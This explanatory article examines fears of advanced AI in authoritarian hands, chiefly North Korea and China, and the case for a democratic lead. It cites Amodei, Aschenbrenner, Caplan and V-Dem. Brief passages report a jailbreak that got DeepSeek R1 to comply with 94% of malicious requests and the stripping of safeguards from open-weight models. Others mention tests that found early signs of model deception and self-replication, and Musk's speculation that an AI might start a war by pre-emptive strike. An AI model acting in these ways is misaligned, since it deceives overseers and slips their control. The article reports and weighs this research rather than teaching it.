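# Advanced AI in the hands of North Korea and other authoritarian states, and whether democracies should lead its development

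## What the concern is and where it came from

For about a decade, politicians, researchers and the heads of AI companies have argued over what would happen if a dictatorship came to control very powerful artificial intelligence. North Korea is the usual example, but the concern covers authoritarian states in general, also called autocracies, where people cannot remove their rulers through free elections or hold them to account in independent courts. Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed human experts at most intellectual work, including research and military planning. Some of the arguments are about a possible later stage, superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

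Many people reason that democracies must develop advanced AI first to keep a dictatorship from doing so. That conclusion affects how fast companies build AI, who may buy the chips for it and whether any government can risk slowing down.

### The argument in steps

In outline the concern runs like this:

1. Advanced AI gives great power to whoever controls it.
2. Some states would use that power with few restraints, because nobody at home can stop their rulers.
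3. At least one such state might obtain it.
4. So the world would become less stable.

The claim about power comes in a strong and a weak form. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the strong form the dominance doctrine. It holds that once AI carries out most AI research, the supply of human experts no longer limits progress and better models help to build still better ones, so any gap between the leader and the rest widens by itself. A small lead could then become permanent. The leader would also turn its AI into weapons, such as coordinated drone swarms, missile defences good enough to blunt a nuclear strike, and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation. It would eventually gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to disarm every rival cheaply and at little risk.

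Two other schools in the same taxonomy reject this. Believers in the extinction doctrine accept the speed and the power but doubt that anybody would stay in control of a superintelligence, so it would hardly matter which government built it. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over a great deal of human work without letting one state prevail over all the others. The weak form of the claim survives the second objection, because AI that gave competent help with a biological weapon would be dangerous in the wrong hands even if it could not deliver world domination.

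The claim that democracies are more restrained in using power is older than AI. An elected leader who wants to use a new weapon faces constraints from voters, courts, a legislature and a press that Kim Jong Un does not face. The historical record offers some evidence of how much these constraints affect a country's conduct abroad.

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. The developer sets these numbers by training, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust them over weeks or months while processing vast amounts of data. "Compute" means the chips and the time on them. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, a laboratory short of compute has a harder time running experiments, training bigger models and serving many users, though efficient methods can make up part of the shortfall, as they did for the Chinese company DeepSeek.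 Only a handful of companies have enough compute to train a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time. Running a finished model takes far less compute, so a state that could never train a frontier model might still use one if it stole the weights or, in the case of an open-weight model, downloaded the weights the developer had published.

Getting a capable model is therefore much easier than getting the best one, which is what the dominance doctrine is about. A lot of confusion in this debate comes from people who show that a dictatorship could get a capable model and then write as if it had the best one.

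### What "destabilise" can mean

The word covers at least four fears, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The most obvious danger is war between states. A ruler who believes AI has improved their chances of winning may attack, or neighbours who fear what that ruler will soon be able to do may attack first.

Another concern is terror and crime on a larger scale. In February 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, named "North Korea, or Iran, or even Russia" as states that might misuse AI to make biological weapons. In the BBC's *Ex-Google boss fears for AI 'Bin Laden scenario'*, he discusses such governments together with a lone "truly evil person". Grouping them makes sense for this fear, since neither needs an army or a lead in technology to kill a lot of people.

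The word "instability" fits permanent repression at home poorly, because the danger is a political order so secure that nothing inside or outside the country can change it for a very long time. Writers on the subject call this lock-in. In a 2025 strategy paper quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks and others warn that AI surveillance "might enable an unshakable totalitarian regime". Such a regime could be catastrophic for its own people and still leave its neighbours alone.

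The last concern is that existing deterrence could collapse. Nuclear powers have avoided attacking one another largely because each could hit back after a first strike. If AI let one side find the other's submarines, shoot down its missiles or paralyse its command systems, the threat of retaliation would lose its force. This complicates the case for democracies leading AI development, because the effect would be the same if a democracy held the advantage, and a rival that saw it coming would have a reason to act early.

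These dangers require very different levels of AI. A biological attack might need one capable model and some skilled people. Better surveillance of a captive population might need a model a year or two out of date and many cameras. Overturning nuclear deterrence would probably require a substantial lead in AI over the other nuclear powers and the factories to turn designs into hardware. The concern therefore depends heavily on which authoritarian state is in question.

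### Which states are authoritarian

The most widely used count comes from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of country experts to rate political institutions. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts countries into four types of regime.

| Regime type | What defines it | Countries, end of 2025 | Share of world population | Examples |
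|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | 7% | Germany, Japan, Taiwan |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory freedom of expression and association | 56 | 19% | Brazil, Poland, United States |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections take place, but without enough freedom or fairness | 57 | 46% | India, Russia, Türkiye |
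| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | 28% | China, North Korea, Saudi Arabia |

That makes 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, with about three quarters of humanity in the autocracies. Nord and colleagues count 13 electoral democracies that could be autocracies and 8 electoral autocracies that could be democracies, so the true number of democracies might be anywhere from 74 to 95. The United States fell out of the top class in 2025, which matters for any plan that depends on American leadership.

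When people in AI policy talk about authoritarian states, they nearly always mean China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Rivalry with the United States sets these four apart as much as the way they choose their rulers. Hardly anyone worries about advanced AI in Jordan or Laos, though both are closed autocracies.

### North Korea and China

V-Dem puts North Korea and China in the same class. For the argument about AI they have little else in common.

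North Korea is a personalist regime, an autocracy in which one leader, not a party or a military council, controls appointments and policy. It is isolated, partly by choice and partly because of sanctions, and has few chips. It has nuclear weapons and does some AI research, but has no laboratory anywhere near the frontier.

China's very large ruling party governs the world's second-largest economy, which trades with nearly every country. China also has the only AI laboratories outside the United States that work near the frontier. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, finds that these laboratories have narrowed the gap with the best Western language models despite a serious shortage of compute. Most of them publish their models' weights. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts more than 100,000 derivatives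 of one family, Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese and North Korean cases are connected because North Korea can try to run the models that Chinese companies give away.

Arguments that begin with North Korea tend to end with China because each country supports a different step of the argument above. North Korea makes the claim about restraint easy to believe. In a February 2026 poll by AP-NORC (2026), 54% of Americans called it an enemy, compared with 41% for Russia and 31% for China. YouGov (2026) found that 85% were worried about its nuclear weapons, slightly more than were worried about Iran's. But it is hard to believe that North Korea could obtain the most advanced AI. China could clearly build such AI, though how it would use it is open to dispute. An argument that combines North Korea's ruler with China's laboratories therefore looks stronger than the case for concern about either country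 alone.

The clearest example dates from January 2026, when the American government was moving to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called this "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). His concern was chip sales to China, and he mentioned North Korea only to convey alarm about them.

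There may be a good case for democracies racing to lead AI development, but it has to rest on facts about China, a rival that could take the lead. North Korea is not competing for the lead, so racing against it is pointless. Better protection of model weights, tighter controls on chip smuggling and some care over which models companies publish might keep dangerous AI from North Korea.

### From Putin's remark to the present

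The idea that AI decides who rules the world entered everyday politics through an autocrat, Vladimir Putin. On 1 September 2017, at the start of the Russian school year, he told students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, credits this remark with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, also reported his less famous comments that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and that Russia would share its know-how with the whole world if it came out ahead. Even if that promise was insincere, Putin was warning about monopoly as well as boasting.

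North Korea entered the discussion that same summer, though in a different role from the one it has now. In August 2017, when Kim Jong Un was threatening a missile strike on Guam, Elon Musk wrote that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea", a line that Segarra (2017), in *Elon Musk*, reported alongside Musk's call for regulation. After Putin's speech, Musk wrote in a post reported by Metro that North Korea "should be low on our list" of threats to civilisation because it has no alliances that would drag the world into war. Musk thought competition between states for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause* (Gajanan, 2017) adds that Musk thought an AI might start one itself if it judged a pre-emptive strike the surest path to victory. The best-known comparison between AI and North Korea in 2017 therefore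 played down the threat from North Korea, and the danger Musk had in mind was the race between states for AI.

By the mid-2020s the comparison had reversed. In July 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the *Washington Post* that the world must choose between a democratic AI and an authoritarian one, with "no third option". Ma (2024) notes in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* that the article cited Putin's line as evidence of what authoritarian governments want. Amodei's essays from 2024 onwards argue for a lasting democratic lead, as does *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner with a chapter titled "The Free World Must Prevail". Schmidt's warning followed in 2025, and North Korea was now a possible owner of the technology.

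US presidents of both parties took up the same theme. Joe Biden emphasized keeping AI away from adversaries such as China, and Donald Trump spoke of a race for "global dominance" (Pew Research Center, 2026). *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump rejected calls to slow down in September 2026, saying "whoever wins AI wins", which resembles Putin's position nine years earlier.

In late 2026 the United States is ahead. It has 74% of the world's compute, according to a White House estimate that Kumari cites. Its best models are months ahead of China's, down from a lead that DW puts at up to five years. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*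 (2026). The American lead in making chips is wider. Amodei put it at "many years" in the Davos interview, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026), and its size helps explain why so much of the argument is about selling chips. But Pew Research Center found that Americans are three times as likely to say China is more advanced in AI as to say the United States is, though many were unsure.

### Where people disagree

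Four positions have come out of this history. One is that powerful AI is most dangerous in authoritarian hands, which does not by itself imply any policy. Another is that democracies should therefore develop advanced AI first, stay ahead, and use their lead to set terms for everyone else, a plan often called the entente strategy. Opponents of that plan think racing is the greater danger because it leaves less time to make AI safe and gives rivals reason to fear one another. Some critics reject dividing the world into democracies and autocracies, either because they think it misdescribes who is dangerous or because they think it hides the power of companies and democratic governments.

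People combine these views. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead, but he also wants pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. According to Kumari, he accepts that the size of the lead limits how much democracies can slow down on their own. Someone else might agree entirely about the danger of a dictatorship with superintelligence and still think a race is the worst way to prevent one.

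Values account for some of the disagreement. Much of the rest comes down to five questions of fact:

- What could North Korea actually obtain, and by what route?
- Do dictatorships with powerful new weapons start more wars?
- Does AI help dictatorships to last longer?
- Would democracies use a lead well, and would they remain democracies while they held it?
- Can anyone keep a lead in AI, and would it buy time for safety?

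## The case that powerful AI is most dangerous in authoritarian hands

People who think powerful AI is most dangerous in authoritarian hands make four claims. A ruler with such AI would no longer need soldiers, police and clerks who might refuse an order. No court, newspaper or election would correct the ruler's mistakes. The same AI would give the regime power over other countries. The regime's rule might also never end. These are factual claims, mostly about the future. How bad such a world would be, compared with the other things that could go wrong with AI, is a question of values.

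### Rulers who need nobody's help

Dictators depend on many people to open letters, guard prisons and, in a crisis, shoot at crowds, and any of these people can refuse. When the Romanian army changed sides in December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power the same day, and a firing squad shot him three days later.

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that today's autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they depend on people to carry out orders, and "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". A regime that used AI to enforce its orders would not have this limit. His company, Anthropic, repeats the point in *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China. Its example is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications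 to repress people on a scale that human staff could not manage alone.

In the twentieth century, the reluctance of ordinary enforcers was often a weak limit on totalitarian governments. In "The Totalitarian Threat," a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimates that such governments killed over 100 million civilians, 65 million of them in Mao's China. Human beings carried out all of those killings. Stalin and Mao were also very secure in power while they were starving millions of people. Enforcers' reluctance seems to matter most in a crisis, when a regime's survival depends on whether a few army units obey. If AI removed this limit, it might therefore do more to prevent revolutions than to worsen everyday cruelty.

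The ruler would still need the people who train, repair and supply the AI. But there would be far fewer of them, and a small group is easier to watch and to pay well.

### Amodei's four tools

Amodei is writing about AI well beyond what exists now. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning a huge number of copies of a model working together, each better than human experts. He lists the four uses that worry him most.

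The most obvious danger is a swarm of autonomous weapons. No army has enough soldiers to follow every citizen around, and soldiers can refuse to fire. Amodei imagines millions or even billions of armed drones that could defeat any army in the world and also track everyone at home. Each drone would have its own AI, and a stronger AI would coordinate them all. He sees the drones in Ukraine as an early warning, though he grants that they are not yet fully autonomous. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is more doubtful. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply to Anthropic's paper, he says people have overhyped the role of AI in drones.

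Authoritarian states already practise mass surveillance, but their secret police can collect far more than they have time to read, so they must choose whom to investigate. Powerful AI could break into almost any computer, read every message and transcribe every recorded conversation. Amodei thinks it could then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so outright, and detect disloyal groups before they grow.

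Personalised propaganda has the weakest evidence behind it. A propaganda ministry broadcasts much the same message to everyone, but an AI agent could be a companion to each citizen and study them for years. Amodei thinks this could brainwash many people, perhaps most, into any ideology. He points to people who fall in love with chatbots and to "AI psychosis", delusions that seem to develop during long conversations with them. These cases show that AI can strongly influence some people who sought it out, but a state would have to persuade a population that had not chosen its AI companion and might well know who controlled it.

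The last tool is an AI strategic adviser, or "virtual Bismarck". Good human advisers are scarce, and they have ambitions of their own. An AI adviser could work on diplomacy, military planning, research and the economy all at once, and could make the other three tools more effective.

Amodei is a leading advocate of this view, but he thinks democracies and companies could abuse these tools too. He ranks the possible abusers by their access to AI, their political power and their record of repression. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI come second, ahead of every other autocracy. Next come non-democratic countries that host large data centres, and then AI companies. North Korea appears in the ranking only as an example of a very repressive country with "no significant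 AI industry at all".

### Mistakes that nobody corrects

Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade the Soviet Union. Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. Caplan argues that totalitarian governments make such mistakes because one person's quirks decide the fate of millions, and because subordinates are afraid that reporting bad news will sound disloyal. Such a government might make a similar mistake with advanced AI by giving control of weapons to a system that nobody had tested properly, and no journalist or opposition politician could object.

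Caplan thinks totalitarian governments are worse at foreseeing disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with the ones they take seriously. Stalin, for example, got nuclear weapons very quickly by making them the overriding priority of the Soviet economy.

AI might give dictators more accurate information. An AI adviser has no family for the secret police to threaten, so it could tell the ruler that the harvest figures are false. Many dictators would not want to hear that and would have the model trained to flatter them, so they would keep making the same mistakes, but with better weapons. A dictator who accepted honest advice would run a more competent regime, which might be less reckless abroad and would probably be harder to overthrow. Amodei assumes this kind of regime when he describes a "virtual Bismarck". Anyone who fears both blundering dictators and brilliant AI-advised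 ones should say which they expect, because the two call for different precautions.

### Power over other countries

Amodei thinks that if one country's military controlled the "country of geniuses" and no other country had anything like it, the result would resemble "a war between humans and mice". He considers two objections.

One objection is that nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. He replies that powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. A regime might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, without ever creating a clear moment for a nuclear response. He admits that none of this may be feasible, but says the stakes are too high to rely on that.

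The other objection is that countries could defend themselves with their own drones and cyberdefences. Amodei agrees, but only if their AI is about as good as the attacker's. Like proponents of the dominance doctrine, he fears that the country leading in AI may pull too far ahead for others to keep up.

Anthropic says the Chinese military is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a regime could deploy a new capability "in weeks, not years". Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have been the first to use it.

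Ding disagrees, because the more than ten technologies he has studied with uses across the whole economy took a long time to spread. Electricity, for example, changed armed forces over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He sees some truth in the claim about Mythos, because Chinese rules might require a laboratory to report software vulnerabilities to the government, but it is unclear whom those rules cover. He also doubts that exported Chinese technology will spread dictatorship. He thinks people who fear this are making the same kind of mistake as Americans who once expected the internet to make other countries democratic.

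Ding grants that AI could spread faster if it can improve itself, but he says little about this possibility. His argument would have a serious gap if AI could itself do the work of adapting organisations to use it, which electricity could never do. Still, Anthropic's "weeks" seem believable for a cyberattack, which needs only software, but much less believable for a fleet of drones, which factories have to build and soldiers have to learn to trust.

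### Why it might be permanent

Caplan asks whether the fall of past totalitarian governments, which tried to control nearly every part of life, was inevitable or lucky. Ordinary authoritarian governments have always been fairly durable.

Caplan argues that totalitarian rule in Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and China ended mostly by luck. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. In the Soviet Union and China, succession brought in leaders who changed course. Khrushchev followed Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping gained power soon after Mao's death and moved towards a market economy. Gorbachev began modest reforms but lost control of them, and the Soviet Union collapsed. Caplan thinks new leaders had become unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to maintain these systems. He rejects the idea that the systems had simply stopped working,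 because conditions were comparatively good when reform began in each country.

He thinks they lost faith largely because they could see freer countries that were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off from such examples, as North Korea does, but then it cannot borrow ideas and falls behind, until its neighbours can remove it at little risk. North Korea has so far done better than this reasoning implies. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice, and nuclear weapons now make the country very risky to attack.

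Caplan's chapter hardly mentions AI. He feared brain scans, genetic screening, new psychiatric drugs and life extension for dictators. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman brought AI into the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). A government could build its goals into AI systems, which do not age. It could keep many copies in different places and use error correction to stop the goals from drifting. If a later decision were in doubt, officials or other AI systems could consult a stored copy of the original. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer, provided it had enough economic and military power to defend itself against everyone else.

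That would deal with succession, but splits within the elite are a separate problem. Caplan thought that better cameras and microphones would do little to prolong totalitarian rule, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to frighten the public. He saw secret sceptics inside the party as the main danger to the regime. The surveillance that Amodei describes could find them by inferring opinions they had never voiced. Replacing officials with AI would also leave fewer people whose loyalty mattered.

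The example set by other countries is the hardest for a regime to eliminate. It would disappear if a single regime ruled the world, or if a few autocratic blocs divided the world between them, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Amodei considers the second scenario a danger even if no bloc can defeat the others. AI could also make isolation easier. A closed country whose AI did its own research would need to borrow fewer ideas from abroad, so it could keep foreign influences out without falling as far behind.

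Caplan put a 5% probability on a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and then lasting for at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. He admitted that this involved guesswork. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a breakthrough in a technology such as AI might let one country or bloc subdue the rest. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications made it "highly implausible" that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. If he is right, a dictatorship is unlikely to take over the world through a lead in AI, and the leading democracies cannot count on keeping a lead either.

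Some people who take lock-in seriously have doubts about the argument for it. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky called his own treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that he had only informal notes by Riedel to support it. *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but it assumes that people can make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee for a year, let alone a million years.

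Caplan suggests that permanent totalitarian rule might be worse than human extinction. He also notes that drugs or genetic engineering might produce a population that obeys willingly, so that the regime would hardly need violence. Whether a contented and obedient population would be a catastrophe depends on how much one values freedom apart from happiness, and evidence cannot settle that. Nor can it settle the boldest position Amodei discusses, that autocracy is not an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. These judgements affect policy, because someone who thinks permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction will accept a greater risk of extinction to prevent it.

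### Do authoritarian states take less care over safety?

A careless dictatorship would probably fail to build AI obedient enough to keep it in power forever, but it could still cause a disaster. Carelessness is therefore a separate concern from permanent rule. The evidence is almost entirely about China.

Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. None had published results on whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic adds that an independent assessment in April 2026 found Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 much less likely than American frontier models to refuse requests about such weapons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied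 with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone who downloads them can remove their safeguards.

Anthropic competes with these companies, and critics accuse it of stirring up fear to limit competition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. The gap between 94% and 8% is still too large to dismiss as a rival's spin, but it comes from one technique and one DeepSeek model from May 2025.

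A wider comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), in which outside reviewers graded seven companies:

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.64 | C | D |
| OpenAI | C | 2.10 | C | F |
| Google DeepMind | C- | 1.76 | D+ | D- |
| xAI | D | 1.23 | D+ | F |
| Meta | D | 1.06 | D+ | F |
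| Zhipu AI | F | 0.62 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.37 | F | F |

The two Chinese companies came last. But the gap between Anthropic and Meta is more than three times the gap between Meta and Zhipu, so a company's country explains only part of the variation. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans to keep very powerful AI under control. A year later, the best grade on that measure was still only a C-, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). By then, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if it became too dangerous.

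China has more rules on AI than the American debate tends to suggest, though the binding ones mostly address less extreme risks. In 2026, for example, it banned "virtual partner" services for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. For the most extreme risks, the government has relied on voluntary guidance. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describe the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, issued under China's internet regulator, as non-binding but a possible preview of future standards and regulations. The revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but adds no legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

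Chinese institutions test models for serious dangers. According to Import AI, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory examined about 20 Chinese and Western models and reached conclusions much like those of Western researchers. The laboratory found some risk that models could help with weapons of mass destruction, and early signs of deception and self-replication. A state-affiliated institute, CAICT, has also found high risks in Chinese models. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT mostly doesn't disclose which model produced which result, so customers and journalists cannot put pressure on the companies whose models did worst.

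More recent news suggests that practice is improving. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September and October 2026 that the regulator had issued a third version of the framework and warned about loss of control and biological risks. Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, Moonshot restricted Kimi's use for cyberattacks, and ByteDance set up a safety department. Concordia also runs a platform that tests models from leading developers in both countries. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving but progress on preventing loss of control had stalled, and in August it reported that its measures of risk had risen severalfold.

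The Chinese government's idea of safety is a further difficulty. Visitors to China's main AI conference in 2026 heard that laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance and that officials care more about politically sensitive content than about catastrophic misuse, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) says that a consensus on safeguards between Chinese and American developers is worth hoping for, but warns that the party's idea of safety includes political control. Beijing would consider a model safer if it reliably refused to discuss the party's crimes, while most people who worry about lock-in would consider it less safe.

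Leading Chinese laboratories published less about safety in 2025, and at least some of their models were much easier to misuse, but the evidence does not show that dictatorship was the cause. These companies were behind, short of chips and often giving their models away, and any of those could lead a company to spend less on safety. Several people told the Asia Society that American chip restrictions leave laboratories with less computing power for testing. If the Chinese Communist Party decided that uncontrolled AI threatened its rule, it could also quickly force every laboratory in the country to test for that danger, much as Stalin could direct the whole Soviet economy toward building the bomb.

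## The case that democracies should lead and stay ahead

Powerful AI might be most dangerous in a dictator's hands without it following that democracies should build it first. North Korea never joined the treaty that bans nerve gas, yet the United States destroyed the last of its own stockpile in 2023, because a country loses little by falling behind in nerve gas. The case for leading in AI needs four more premises:

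1. Somebody will build advanced AI soon, whatever democracies decide.
2. Being ahead in AI gives a country great and lasting power.
3. Democracies can get ahead and stay there.
4. They would use their lead better than a dictatorship would.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the transition to powerful AI "inevitable". He thinks the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. He expects that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he sees no way to hold them to a promise to stop. The case for a democratic lead depends heavily on that last point, because if governments could verify a halt, a world in which nobody had superintelligence might be safer than one in which democracies had it.

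A country might also be safe without being ahead. If defence only requires AI about as good as the attacker's, as Amodei accepts, that is a reason to keep level with China but not to be two years in front. Advocates of a lead want one because they think a close race would make everybody careless. Some also want leverage over how dictators treat their own people.

### A lead as time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the boldest version of the case in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. An American-led coalition with no great advantage in numbers destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in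 military technology. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years in AI could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

The coalition had already built its better weapons and trained soldiers to use them. A country with better AI would still have to do both, and Aschenbrenner assumes robot factories would make this quick.

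Aschenbrenner also argues that a long lead would make AI development safer, and this argument doesn't depend on winning a war. A laboratory using AI to build better AI might find that it can no longer be sure of controlling the result. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months to test its systems, or move much of its compute from making AI more capable to making it safer, and still finish first. Aschenbrenner calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. With a two-month lead, he thinks, the laboratory would almost certainly keep going without doing either.

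He has little hope for a treaty as an alternative. The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither side would gain much by cheating and building a few more. But if a few months' head start in AI could decide everything, cheating would be very tempting.

But the same reasoning discourages the leader from slowing down. Aschenbrenner says a lead of "mere months" might be decisive, and a president who believed him would be very reluctant to give up six months of that lead for testing.

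Once the United States was clearly going to win, Aschenbrenner would offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI, in return for a share of AI's peaceful benefits and an American promise not to interfere in their affairs. North Korea is one of his reasons for wanting such limits. Situational Awareness cites an American assessment that North Korea has a national programme to develop biological weapons but only "limited ability" to genetically engineer biological products. Stolen AI could supply the expertise it lacks. A lead over China would not prevent that theft, so he also wants much tighter security at American laboratories.

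### The entente strategy

Amodei sees no strong reason to believe that AI naturally favours democracy, so in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) he proposes an "entente strategy". The name comes from a then forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Max Tegmark, a physicist who opposes the plan, reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

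A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would use this advantage, which might be temporary, to gain military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Eventually its isolated opponents would do better to accept the same bargain than to "fight a superior foe". At best the result would be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

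Amodei compares this sharing of benefits to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. But the United States also gave Iran its first research reactor under that programme, and when Iran began enriching uranium to 20% in 2010, it said it needed the fuel for that reactor.

Amodei's bargain would threaten a dictator much more than Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference might prevent a war, but it would do nothing about repression at home, even if that repression became permanent. Amodei wants to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries too. He imagines every citizen carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, and the regime being unable to block it. His bargain takes lock-in more seriously, but a ruler who expects it to end in revolution has little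 reason to accept it and good reason to sabotage the coalition's AI while there is still time.

### The coalition Amodei proposed in June 2026

Amodei filled in many of the details in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), where he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

Amodei's plan needs allies because no country makes advanced chips alone. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips, and that factories in Taiwan make most American-designed ones. Amodei wants coalition members to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and jointly deny them to adversaries. He would expand and tighten the American export controls,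 and he supports two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step.

Members would also defend one another with AI and against it. Together they would produce enough drones and cyberdefences, set aside computing power for classified work and share intelligence gathered with AI. Amodei does not say whether an attack on one member would commit the others to war.

Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like the ones he proposes for the United States:

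- Autonomous weapons must answer to courts, legislatures and senior human commanders.
- Governments may not use fully autonomous weapons at home.
- Governments may not get around privacy law by buying citizens' data in bulk from companies.
- People facing legal or regulatory action may use AI at least as capable as the government's.

The United States, the coalition's most important member, would have to change its laws to meet Amodei's conditions. He says current law allows the bulk purchase of data for domestic surveillance.

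Democracies with similar values would join first. Less like-minded countries could follow once they were prepared to meet the coalition's standards, and every member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The conditions Amodei lists concern how a government uses AI, so a monarchy could in principle meet them and an elected government could fail to. Besides getting help with defence, members would coordinate safety rules, approve new medicines faster and support one another through waves of unemployment.

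Amodei wants joining the coalition to become steadily more attractive and staying outside less so. Ideally the whole world would join, but if it did not, he thinks the coalition would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that remained repressive. He leaves open who would decide whether a member had broken the rules. Smaller members might reasonably worry about that, since it would be hard to expel the United States.

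### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, explains what the company thinks depends on chip policy. It describes two possible worlds two years later.

| | Democracies well ahead | Neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 12 to 24 months behind, and the gap is growing | A few months behind |
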